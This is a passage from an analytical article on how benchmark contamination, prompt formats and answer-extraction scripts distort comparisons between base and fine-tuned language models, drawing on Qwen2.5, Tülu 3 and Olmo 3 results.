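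| Benchmark | Pepper (base) | Garlic (base with leaked test sets) | Pepper after SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 52.0 | 64.9 | 52.6 |
| Belebele (reading comprehension) | 70.4 | 80.2 | 75.8 |
| ARC-Challenge | 54.9 | 59.2 | 66.6 |
| HellaSwag | 72.7 | 74.5 | 75.6 |

Fine-tuning raised Pepper's MMLU score by only 0.6 points, while the leak added nearly 13. If fine-tuning Garlic had led to the same score of 52.6, the drop would have looked like a 12-point alignment tax. Godey and colleagues didn't fine-tune Garlic, so we don't know how much of the leaked material it would have retained.

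Garlic also improved on some benchmarks outside the leaked data, by up to 17 points on CareQA's medical questions, perhaps because it had practice at answering exam questions. Testing a base model on an unseen benchmark therefore won't necessarily reveal contamination, because the score on that benchmark can rise too.

### Qwen2.5 and leaked maths problems

Alibaba's Qwen2.5 is the best-known case of suspected pretraining leakage in a popular base model. Researchers had reported that reinforcement learning improved its maths scores even when the rewards were random, while the same training did little for Llama. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) investigated whether memorized test problems were the reason in *Reasoning or Memorization?*.

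"Reasoning or Memorization? Unreliable Results of Reinforcement Learning Due to Data Contamination" tested whether models could complete MATH-500 problems from the first 60% of the text. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases and gave the right answer in 53.6%, although it had not received the full question. The figures for Llama 3.1 8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a version of LiveMathBench released after Qwen2.5, the Qwen model reproduced none of the problems and answered 2% correctly. This contrast is hard to explain unless Qwen's pretraining data contained MATH-500 problems.

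The researchers then built a benchmark that could not have leaked. *RandomCalculation* consists of automatically generated arithmetic expressions with 1 to 20 steps. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 problems of one length and tested it on 300 others:

- With correct rewards, the model improved steadily and eventually beat the best of 16 attempts by the original model.
- With random rewards or rewards for a common wrong answer, any improvement was small and unstable.
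- With rewards reversed, so that wrong answers earned them, performance collapsed.

Wu and colleagues conclude that random rewards helped on MATH-500 because they led the model to retrieve memorized answers. That would be the kind of dormant leak that creates a false gain. But the long arithmetic in *RandomCalculation* is quite different from competition maths, and its rewards differed too, giving partial credit for answers close to the right one. Random rewards might also encourage a way of working that helps on competition problems but not on arithmetic.

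*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) partly answers this objection with LiveMathBench, whose problems are closer to those in MATH-500. Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with false rewards did not discernibly improve its score on LiveMathBench. Qwen3-8B showed the same signs of memorization, but the Llama and Olmo models did not. However, LiveMathBench is so hard for these models that it may not show a modest improvement. In tests by Wu and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved only 7 of its 100 problems.

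Qwen2.5's contamination also affects the experiment by Kocyigit and Yildirim, which treats the released Qwen2.5 checkpoints as clean. If those checkpoints had already trained on GSM8K or MBPP questions, the experiment measured only the effect of five more copies. The Olmo 3 team wanted researchers to be able to avoid this difficulty, so it released a separate version for reinforcement learning directly from the base model and checked the training problems against the pretraining and mid-training data.

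### Different prompts for the two models

A base model continues text, so testers usually give it a few worked examples and let it complete the next one. An instruct model usually gets the question inside its chat template, so the two scores come from different tests. Using the same prompt for both doesn't make the comparison fair, because a chat template is unfamiliar to many base models.

Wu and colleagues tested two Qwen pairs on MATH-500 with and without the template, without worked examples in either case:

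| Model | Base, no template | Instruct, no template | Difference | Base, template | Instruct, template | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 67.6 | 72.8 | 5.2 | 40.0 | 72.2 | 32.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 72.2 | 83.6 | 11.4 | 50.6 | 82.2 | 31.6 |

For Qwen2.5-7B, the template raises the apparent gain from 5 points to 32, nearly all of it by lowering the base model's score. The instruct model scores about the same with or without the template. Wu and colleagues found that much of the apparent gain from reinforcement learning on Qwen2.5-Math-7B was adaptation to the template, because training only brought the score back to about what the base model had achieved without the template.

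Dropping the template isn't always enough to make the baseline fair. Llama 3.1 8B's base model scored 1.6% on MATH-500 when prompted with only the question, compared with 43.6% for the instruct model. A base model of this size can probably solve more than 1.6% of the problems, but it needs examples to show that a solution should come next.

### Finding the answer in the output

The scoring script can distort the comparison just as much. Lambert and colleagues found that a more permissive rule for extracting the final answer can by itself raise a MATH score by up to 10 points. That is more than the 8 points their model lost when they removed all the maths data from the SFT mixture. A base model is more likely to state its answer in an unexpected form, or to invent another question after it, so strict extraction tends to exaggerate the gain from fine-tuning.

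The Olmo 3 team saw an extreme case when it put the Tülu 3 SFT data into mid-training. With the special chat markers included, the model scored 0 on GSM8K because it had learned to print the markers in its answers, and the scoring script could no longer read those answers. The model scored 49.4 without the markers and 46.0 with a template written in ordinary text.

A scoring script can distort the difference between two models' scores even if it treats both models alike. Schaeffer and colleagues found that a widely used testing tool, EleutherAI's LM Evaluation Harness, marked only about 70% of MATH's reference solutions as correct, and they worked with its developers to fix the error. If a script rejects 30% of correct answers from both models, true scores of 40 and 60 become 28 and 42, and a gain of 20 points shrinks to 14.

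### How to score both models fairly

A fair comparison tries the same set of prompts on both models, such as a bare question, a question with worked examples, and each of these inside the chat template. The tester should choose the best prompt for each model on a separate set of questions, then run each model on the benchmark once with its chosen prompt. This compares what the models can do. A tester who wants to know what a user gets from a bare question should report that comparison separately.

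Choosing a prompt by its benchmark score favors whichever model is tested with more prompts. Godey and colleagues tested their instruct models with and without a chat template and reported the higher score for each task. They did this to avoid penalizing a model for its format, which is reasonable when comparing instruct models with each other. But they tested their base models in only one format, so part of the 11.7-point rise on ARC-Challenge could come from reporting the higher of two scores for the instruct models.

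The higher of two scores tends to be slightly too high by chance. If both prompts are equally good and their scores have independent errors with a standard error of s, the higher score is on average s/√π, or about 0.56s, above the true value. For a score of 60% on HumanEval, where s is 3.8 points, that is 2.1 points. The excess is smaller when both prompts are tested on the same questions, because their errors are partly shared.

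The tester should use the same permissive answer-extraction script for both models, and first check that it accepts practically all of the reference solutions. If the script can't extract an answer from 30% of the base model's responses, its score isn't a fair measure of the model. If these problems persist, fine-tuning both models equally on the task, as in train-before-test, can also remove differences in format.

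None of this removes a pretraining leak. To avoid one, the tester needs questions written after the base model's training data ended, and they should be easy enough for the base model to solve a fair share. When the pretraining data is public, the tester can also search it for the benchmark questions and compare the gain that remains after retraining on matched and unmatched questions. A much smaller gain on the matched questions suggests that the leak had already raised the base score, while a much larger one suggests that fine-tuning helped the model produce answers it had memorized but wasn't giving. Matched questions may also be easier or harder than the rest, so only a second base model, pretrained without them, can show whether the leak caused the difference.

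## Which gains over the base model remain after filtering

After fine-tuning on filtered data, Llama 3.1 8B is still much better than its base model at following instructions, solving maths word problems and writing short programs. Its scores on knowledge tests either barely change or fall. Only some of the gains carry over to tests that the developers hadn't used while building the model.

### One base model and two filtered mixtures

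The main results for Tülu 3 compare it with other instruct models, so they don't show how much it improved on its own base model. Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025) make this comparison in *Fixing It in Post*. They fine-tuned the Llama 3.1 8B base model on the Tülu 3 SFT mixture, then tested the base and fine-tuned models with the same software and number of worked examples. They separately fine-tuned the base model on SmolTalk, a more conversational mixture of about a million examples, which its developers had also filtered with n-grams.

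| Benchmark | Base | After Tülu 3 SFT | Change | Change with SmolTalk | Overlap before filtering | Related test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 12.5 | 74.1 | +61.6 | +62.1 | – | IFEval-OOD: no gain from persona data |
| HumanEval | 34.8 | 58.5 | +23.8 | +19.8 | 70.7% | BigCodeBench: no comparable base score |
| GSM8K | 50.6 | 74.4 | +23.7 | +24.1 | – | DeepMind Mathematics: +9.0 from maths data |
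| HumanEval+ | 28.7 | 45.4 | +16.7 | +15.6 | same problems as HumanEval | as for HumanEval |
| MATH | 6.0 | 12.3 | +6.3 | +4.5 | 18.2% | as for GSM8K |
| MuSR | 38.0 | 42.9 | +4.9 | +0.5 | – | – |
| TruthfulQA | 45.2 | 46.4 | +1.2 | +10.5 | 19.1% (dataset left out) | – |
| MMLU | 65.0 | 62.9 | −2.1 | −2.2 | 10.3% (dataset left out) | MMLU-Pro: −4.0 |
| GPQA | 31.5 | 27.8 | −3.7 | −2.7 | – | – |
| MMLU-Pro | 32.7 | 28.7 | −4.0 | −1.0 | – | – |
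| BBH (BigBenchHard) | 46.5 | 39.1 | −7.4 | −1.0 | – | – |

The overlap column gives the share of a benchmark's questions that matched a dataset considered for Tülu 3. A dash means no figure. The published GPQA row repeats the MuSR scores, evidently by mistake, so the GPQA figures here come from the published averages. Scores on three other benchmarks (ARC-Challenge, HellaSwag and WinoGrande) changed by less than a point with the Tülu 3 mixture.

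The average over all 14 benchmarks rose from 41.7 to 50.3, but the net gain came from five of them. IFEval rose by 61.6 points, which added 61.6 / 14 = 4.4 points to the average. GSM8K, MATH and the two coding tests added another 5.0 points, and the other nine benchmarks together lowered the average by 0.9.

The large gains are much larger than the noise from the choice of questions. On HumanEval, for example, the fine-tuned model solved 39 more of the 164 problems than the base model, a difference of more than four standard errors. The two mixtures also produced similar gains on IFEval, GSM8K and the coding tests. The MuSR gain is less convincing because it nearly disappeared with SmolTalk.

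Cleaning Evol CodeAlpaca lowered another model's HumanEval score by 2.4 points. If the unfiltered mixture had raised the score here by the same amount, on top of the 23.8-point gain that remains after filtering, leaks would have produced 2.4 / (23.8 + 2.4), or about 9%, of the total gain. This is a rough estimate, and the real share could be larger if both filters missed reworded problems.

### What each training stage adds

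Those scores stop after SFT, but the released Tülu 3 model also went through DPO and RLVR. *Olmo 3* includes scores for the Llama 3.1 base models, which allow a rough comparison across all the stages. The base scores in the table below come from a different test suite than the later scores, with different prompts, so **every step from base to SFT is approximate**. The scores from SFT onward all come from the same suite.

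| Post-trained model | Benchmark | Base | SFT | DPO | RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | GSM8K | 56.4 | 76.2 | 84.3 | 87.6 |
| Tülu 3 8B | MATH | 19.2 | 31.5 | 42.0 | 43.7 |
| Tülu 3 8B | DeepMind Mathematics | 24.1 | 32.3 | 33.0 | 35.4 |
| Tülu 3 70B | GSM8K | 81.2 | 91.1 | 93.5 | 93.5 |
| Tülu 3 70B | MATH | 40.2 | 53.7 | 62.3 | 63.0 |
| Tülu 3 70B | DeepMind Mathematics | 40.3 | 49.7 | 49.4 | 49.8 |
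| Tülu 3 70B | DROP | 78.3 | 77.2 | 74.1 | 74.3 |
| Olmo 3 7B Think | MATH | 40.0 | 94.4 | 92.4 | 95.1 |
| Olmo 3 7B Think | BBH | 63.5 | 84.1 | 83.7 | 86.6 |
| Olmo 3 7B Think | MMLU | 66.9 | 74.9 | 74.8 | 77.8 |

On GSM8K, Tülu 3 8B gained about 20 points from SFT, 8 from DPO and 3 from RLVR. If an experimenter removes some SFT data, retrains and tests the model right after SFT, the result can explain only the first 20 points, because the other 11 come from DPO and RLVR, which have their own training data.

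The SFT and DPO stages also share prompts. Lambert and colleagues used 14,200 prompts from the cleaned Evol CodeAlpaca and 8,677 from the cleaned NuminaMath-TIR in their DPO data. Measuring the full effect of the leaks would therefore require putting the contaminated versions back into both stages.

The effect of an SFT leak can also grow or shrink during later training. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, reinforcement learning on clean problems removed part of the inflation. To measure how contamination affects a released model's scores, an experimenter has to compare filtered and unfiltered models after the last training stage.

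Much of the RLVR gain probably comes from training on problems similar to the test's. Lambert and colleagues used only MATH's training set for RLVR on the largest Tülu 3 model, which has 405 billion parameters. Its MATH score rose by more than 5 points after 25 training steps.

Olmo 3 Think trains on long written-out reasoning and can use up to 32,768 tokens per answer. Its jump from 40.0 to 94.4 on MATH therefore combines what it learned in SFT with the benefit of working on each problem for much longer. Its training data also had leaks, since Spiesberger found exact copies of ZebraLogic puzzles in the reinforcement-learning data.

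Some gains that appear in an instruct model come from training before SFT. In *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning*, Nvidia applied the same experimental SFT to its base model before and after mid-training on software engineering data. Mid-training raised the resulting score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues to fix, from 48.4% to 61.8% in one agent setup. Anyone who compared the final model with the base from before mid-training would wrongly credit those 13 points to fine-tuning.

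Like SWE-bench, the mid-training data included software issues paired with the code changes that resolved them. Some of the 13 points could therefore come from practice on similar tasks or from leaked test items, and filtering the SFT data would not remove either effect.

### Gains that carry over to other tests

The maths gain from SFT has the best evidence of transfer. When Lambert and colleagues removed all the maths data from the SFT mixture, the model lost 9 points on DeepMind Mathematics, and its GSM8K score fell from 76.2 to 64.1.

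But 64.1 is still well above the base model's score, which was 50.6 in one test suite and 56.4 in the other. About 8 to 14 points of the GSM8K gain therefore seem to come from data that isn't about maths. Conversations and general instructions are unlikely to teach arithmetic, so this part of the gain is probably elicitation. For example, the model may have learned to finish its solution and state a clear answer.

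The same calculation is unreliable for DeepMind Mathematics, because scores on this test depend heavily on the prompt. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Meta's post-trained version of the base model, scored 20.0 with a prompt adapted from base-model testing and 39.4 with one written for chat models. The base model scored 24.1 and the model without maths data scored 23.3, but this doesn't show that the rest of the SFT mixture adds nothing. The 9-point effect of the maths data is more reliable, since both scores come from the same prompt.

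Most of the IFEval gain also seems to come from instruction tuning in general. When trained without the persona data, which includes the practice on IFEval's 25 types of constraint, the model still scored 53.6, about 41 points above the base. Djuhera and colleagues got a similar score, 57.7, by fine-tuning the base model on Orca-AgentInstruct, an older instruction dataset. A base model often doesn't treat a prompt as a request, so almost any instruction data should help.

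DPO improved instruction following more broadly than the persona data had. It raised Tülu 3 8B's score by 8.3 points on IFEval and by 6.3 points on IFEval-OOD, which uses new constraints. The second gain makes it less likely that the persona data failed to raise the IFEval-OOD score because the test is too hard for a model of this size, and more likely that the model learned too narrowly from that data. DPO changed each of the 70-billion-parameter model's scores by less than a point.

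There is less evidence for coding. Tülu 3's unseen coding test was a hard subset of 148 BigCodeBench problems, for which there is no base model score. The 8-billion-parameter model solved 17 of these problems after SFT and 11 at the end of training, while the 70-billion-parameter model went from 18 to 32. The smaller model's drop could easily be chance. The best sign that fine-tuning can improve coding beyond HumanEval is still phi-1, which scored 15 points higher than its base model on 50 problems written specially to test it.

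### Gains that stay on the benchmark

The persona data added 19 points on IFEval and practically nothing on IFEval-OOD, so that part of the gain remains after filtering but does not generalise. The later training stages had a similar effect on maths. Between SFT and the final model, Tülu 3 8B gained 12.2 points on MATH but only 3.1 on DeepMind Mathematics, and the 70B model gained 9.3 and 0.1.

Lambert and colleagues acknowledge that they overfitted to MATH to some extent. Their plausible explanation is that MATH often requires answers in LaTeX, a notation for typesetting formulas, and their models learned to use LaTeX on DeepMind Mathematics too. There it interfered with the reasoning and made answers harder for the scoring script to read. The models may therefore have improved at maths more than the DeepMind score suggests. Rescoring the saved answers with a script that reads LaTeX would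 show, without retraining, how much of the score difference comes from the original script failing to read answers.

There is another way to check for overfitting that doesn't need a base score. Tülu 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct both started from the same base model. If T is Tülu 3's score, L is Llama Instruct's and B is the base model's, then:

(T − B) − (L − B) = T − L

The two instruct scores therefore differ by the same amount as their gains over the base model. If a recipe produces general improvement, its performance relative to Llama Instruct should be about the same on unseen tests as on the tests used to develop it.

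| Skill | Tülu 3's lead on a development test | Tülu 3's lead on an unseen test |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended requests | AlpacaEval 2: +10.3 | HREF: −5.8 |
| Precise instructions | IFEval: +1.8 | IFEval-OOD: −1.8 |
| Maths | MATH: +1.2 | DeepMind Mathematics: −3.9 |
| Coding | HumanEval: −2.4 | BigCodeBench: −8.1 |
| Reasoning | BBH: −2.9 | AGIEval English: −4.9 |
| Knowledge | MMLU: −3.0 | MMLU-Pro: −4.8 |

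Tülu 3 does worse relative to Llama Instruct on the unseen test in every row. The main exception is GPQA, another unseen knowledge test, where it leads by 6.9 points. The pattern is similar for the 70-billion-parameter models, with the biggest changes on open-ended requests and maths. On open-ended requests, Tülu 3 leads by 16.4 points on AlpacaEval 2 but trails by 3.3 on HREF. In maths, it leads by 6.6 points on MATH but trails by 12.6 on DeepMind Mathematics.

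Overfitting to the development tests would produce this pattern, but Llama Instruct isn't a neutral point of comparison. Meta hasn't published the model's post-training data and may have developed it using some of the tests that were unseen for Tülu 3. If so, Tülu 3 would fall behind on those tests even if its own gains were completely general.

The change on open-ended requests is hard to dismiss because HREF and AlpacaEval 2 contain such similar requests. For HREF, Lambert and colleagues had professional writers produce new prompts and reference answers for 11 everyday tasks, such as summarizing and rewriting. Both tests measure how often a model's response beats another model's, but AlpacaEval 2 uses a GPT-4 model as the judge, while HREF mostly uses Llama 3.1 70B Instruct.

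The choice of judge could explain some of the reversal. Tülu 3's DPO data favored responses that GPT-4o rated highly, which may have taught the model to write in a style that GPT models rate highly. A Llama judge may similarly give higher ratings to Llama's style. On the sample that people also rated, HREF's method agreed with the majority of human judges 69.4% of the time, while individual people agreed with each other 67% of the time. This is reassuring overall, but it doesn't rule out a small bias toward Llama.

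### Losses that a leak could hide

The MMLU score fell by about 2 points with both filtered mixtures. A leak could have reversed the sign. LMSYS-Chat-1M, which the Tülu 3 team left out, overlapped with 10.3% of MMLU. Using the formula for maximum inflation, that leak could have added at most:

0.103 × (1 − 0.629) = 0.038, or 3.8 points

A leak with just over half the maximum effect would have made the 2.1-point loss look like a gain. Real leaks in instruction data have often had much smaller effects, so this shows only that a leak could hide such a loss.

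The published Tülu 3 scores also leave some doubt about whether there was a loss. Lambert and colleagues give the 8-billion-parameter SFT model an MMLU score of 62.1 in their comparison of SFT mixtures, but 65.9 in their main results. The base score is 65.0, so the change is either a loss of 2.9 points or a gain of 0.9. Each value is consistent with the average reported in its own table, so neither looks like a typo.

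A change of prompt could explain the difference. The team found that asking models to summarize their reasoning before answering worked better than the usual five-example prompt. Djuhera and colleagues used five examples and got 62.9, close to the lower value. But the prompt may not be the whole explanation, because the 70-billion-parameter model scores slightly higher (79.4 against 78.9) in the table where the smaller model scores lower. The smaller model's BBH score also differs between the two tables (67.9 and 69.7).

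On BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, the direction of the change depends on how the test is run. Djuhera and colleagues found a loss of 7.4 points, but both published Tülu 3 scores are higher than the 63.0 that *Olmo 3* reports for the base model. Lambert's team let the model write out its reasoning, while Djuhera's team followed a public leaderboard that scores the answer options directly. Fine-tuning may have made the model worse at answering immediately and better at working through a problem.

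Most people let an instruct model reason, so they may never notice this loss. But a researcher who tests for an alignment tax with prompts that allow reasoning could easily reach the opposite conclusion from one whose prompts don't.

The loss on DROP, a reading-comprehension test, is clearer. Tülu 3 70B fell from 77.2 after SFT to 74.3 at the end of training, with the same prompt each time. The base model scored 78.3 in the other suite. The team tested DROP with three worked examples and no chat template, similar to how base models are usually tested, so this is one of the fairer comparisons across suites. InstructGPT's score on DROP also fell, one of the original examples of an alignment tax.

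The loss on DROP may partly reflect a lack of practice. The SFT data included 89,982 prompts from Flan, a collection of older language-processing tasks, but the DPO data reused only 12,141 of them. Adding more reading-comprehension questions to the DPO data might restore the score, though that could be another gain from practice on the task. The 8-billion-parameter model lost nothing on DROP, so lack of practice can't be the full explanation.

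### The unusual case of TruthfulQA

Lambert and colleagues trained models on samples of different sizes from their SFT mixture. With more data, the average score rose but the TruthfulQA score fell. The experiments by Djuhera and colleagues show the same decline. Their base model scored 45.2 on TruthfulQA. Training on a representative tenth of the Tülu 3 mixture raised the score to 50.8, but training on the full mixture raised it only to 46.4.

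More fine-tuning data doesn't always lower the score. With SmolTalk, the score rose from 53.8 on a tenth of the data to 55.7 on all of it. The decline with the Tülu 3 mixture must therefore depend at least partly on what the mixture contains. Removing the persona data raised the score by 2.1 points, so that data is one likely contributor.

A leak could have hidden the decline. ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations that users had posted online, overlapped with 19.1% of TruthfulQA. The Tülu 3 team left it out for legal reasons, because the users hadn't agreed to let anyone train models on their conversations. If the team had included it, the leak could have added up to:

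0.191 × (1 − 0.464) = 0.102, or 10.2 points

The decline from a tenth of the mixture to the full mixture was 4.3 points, so a leak with less than half the maximum effect would have cancelled it. The true maximum may be higher, because Chai and colleagues found that leaked TruthfulQA questions also greatly raised scores on the benchmark's other questions, an effect this formula doesn't include.

This may have happened to the previous version, Tülu 2. Its training mixture included ShareGPT conversations, and the models trained on it scored higher on TruthfulQA than the Tülu 3 SFT models, by 2.6 points at 8 billion parameters and 2.1 at 70 billion. This evidence is weak because the two mixtures differ in many other ways. Retraining on the Tülu 3 mixture with the ShareGPT conversations added back, once with the overlapping ones and once without, would test it directly.

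DPO then raised the score by much more than SFT had, from 46.8 to 56.1 for the smaller model and from 55.7 to 67.9 for the larger one. This could be a real benefit of alignment training, since GPT-4o rated the DPO responses partly on truthfulness. But the DPO data also included 41,635 prompts from UltraFeedback, which the team had to clean because of contamination, and the n-gram filter would have missed any reworded test questions. Repeating DPO with the same number of other prompts in place of the UltraFeedback ones would help show whether the gain depends on them.

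### Testing on newly written problems

Questions written after the developers finished collecting their data can't have leaked into it, so they provide a check that doesn't depend on how well a filter works. IFEval-OOD and HREF meet this condition for Tülu 3, because the Tülu 3 team wrote both tests and kept them out of development.

AIME 2025, a maths competition held in February 2025, is a partial check for contamination in Olmo 3. The web pages and academic papers in the model's main pretraining data end in December 2024, so they can't include the 2025 problems. The mid-training and fine-tuning data came from newer collections that might include them.

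*Olmo 3* doesn't give an AIME score for the base models, but it does show what happened after SFT:

| Model | AIME 2024, SFT → final | AIME 2025, SFT → final |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B Think | 69.6 → 71.6 | 57.6 → 64.6 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B Think | 73.5 → 80.6 | 66.2 → 78.1 |

Both models improved more on the newer exam, AIME 2025, than on the older one. The smaller model gained 7.0 points compared with 2.0, and the larger gained 11.9 compared with 7.1. If the later stages had mainly taught the models leaked problems from the older exam, the larger gains would probably be on that exam. The lower scores on AIME 2025 aren't good evidence of contamination either, since each exam has only 30 problems and one may be harder.

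For a full comparison, an experimenter would test both the base and the instruct model on an old benchmark and on new problems of the same kind and difficulty. The amount by which the old benchmark exaggerates the gain is:

excess gain = (instruct − base on old problems) − (instruct − base on new problems)

For example, if fine-tuning raised the GSM8K score by 24 points but the score on new word problems by only 20, the excess would be 4 points. That excess would include the effect of any leaks the filter missed, but it would exclude most of the benefit of learning the format, which helps equally on both sets of problems.

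Measuring an excess this small takes many new problems. An experimenter could test both models on GSM8K's 1,319 questions and 1,000 new ones. If the scores were close to those of Llama 3.1 8B before and after SFT, treating all four as independent would give the excess a standard error of about 2.8 points and a 95% interval of about ±5.5 points, which is too wide to detect a 4-point excess. Comparing the two models question by question should narrow the interval.

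Olmo 3 and Nemotron 3.5 suit this experiment because their developers have released both the base and post-trained models. The experimenter would need to write the problems after the release and keep them private until testing ends.
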